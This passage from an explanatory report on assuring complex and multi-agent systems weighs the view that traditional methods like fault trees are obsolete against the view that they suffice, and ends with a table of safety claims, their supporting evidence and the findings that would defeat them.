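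The SCSC group's view is that traditional tools and techniques can't adequately analyse today's complex systems, and that the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An appendix to its *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025) listed some of the inadequacies. DNV, which sells assurance services, takes a similar view in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 2*, writing that component reliability can't determine the safety of a complex system.

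Safety researchers at the University of York are more inclined to build on existing methods. According to the SCSC newsletter, one of them, Hawkins, told the 2025 symposium that engineers should get better at using the techniques they have and don't need more. He pointed to structured arguments, ways of recording challenges to them, and indicators for monitoring a safety case throughout a system's life.

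The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The tools Hawkins listed are mostly for arguing that a system is safe, whereas the SCSC group criticises tools for analysing how it behaves. Someone could accept both that safety arguments need better practice and that fault trees can't represent a feedback loop. The SCSC group also writes that its tools can "replace or augment" traditional ones, so it doesn't ask engineers to give up fault trees altogether.

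The York researchers don't think design-time evidence is enough. The University of York's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* gives emergent behaviour as one reason why parts of a safety case may turn out to be wrong or insufficient in operation. York has also published *SACE*, a separate safety case process for autonomous systems in complex environments. Two York researchers worked on *Safer Complex Systems* (Burton, McDermid and Garnett, 2021), a framework that covers controls during design, during operation and in management.

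Disagreement remains over what a regulator should accept. If the regulator considered the old methods obsolete, a company could present simulations and tests of the emergency line without a fault tree. The company might then overlook that all the servers share one power supply, because the simulation doesn't include power cuts. It could also overlook the conflict between the two agents, even with an excellent fault tree, if the regulator considered the old methods sufficient.

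The evidence favours using whole-system analysis to supplement methods such as fault trees, rather than replace them. A fault tree for the servers' hardware is as sound as before, because the hardware still meets the method's assumptions. Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of FMEA and STPA also supports using both kinds of method. Ale and Slater criticise both sides of the debate. They think declaring fault trees obsolete doesn't help, but agree that studying components separately no longer suits complex systems.

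Ale and Slater also give an example in which traditional methods can identify a danger and still leave the system vulnerable. In 2023, one wrongly filed flight plan disrupted British air traffic control and delayed flights around the world. They think the usual analyses had almost certainly identified faulty data as a problem, and engineers had installed a safeguard against it. But the way the safeguard handled the faulty plan allowed the whole system to fail. A whole-system analysis would have had to examine what happens to air traffic when the safeguard works.

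### Claims and what would defeat them

An assurance case is easier to challenge if it states in advance what would show each claim to be wrong. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, would have failed under a rule that any unassessed fire hazard defeats the claim of safety. The table lists such conditions for the kinds of claim that a multi-agent system needs.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What would defeat it |
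|---|---|---|
| Known component failures rarely cause the hazard | A fault tree with measured failure rates and a search for common causes | A shared cause missing from the tree, or higher failure rates in operation |
| Each agent's commands are safe in the situations considered | An STPA that people with knowledge of every agent have reviewed | A missing agent, command or situation |
| The agents can never all wait for each other | A model check of every reachable state, with evidence that the software follows the model | A step that other agents can interrupt in reality but not in the model, or more agents than in the model |
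| An accident has a certain low probability | Simulation with rare-event sampling, checked against near misses and measured reaction times | Real behaviour outside the range in the model |
| The assembled system fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 | About 3,000 independent clean runs in realistic conditions | A changed agent, or common situations that the tests left out |
| The system fails less than once in 100 million hours | A proven limit on what the agents can do, or a separately tested monitor with good grounds for independence | A shared cause that disables the agents and the monitor together |
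| The safety case describes the system now in use | Links between versions, and monitoring of every important assumption | A change that nobody reviewed, or an assumption that no longer holds |
| Warnings from operation lead to action | Records of past warnings, who answered them and how quickly | Repeated near misses that nobody followed up |
| No harmful interaction remains undiscovered | No method can establish this, though clean results from several different methods make it more likely | A single new harmful interaction |
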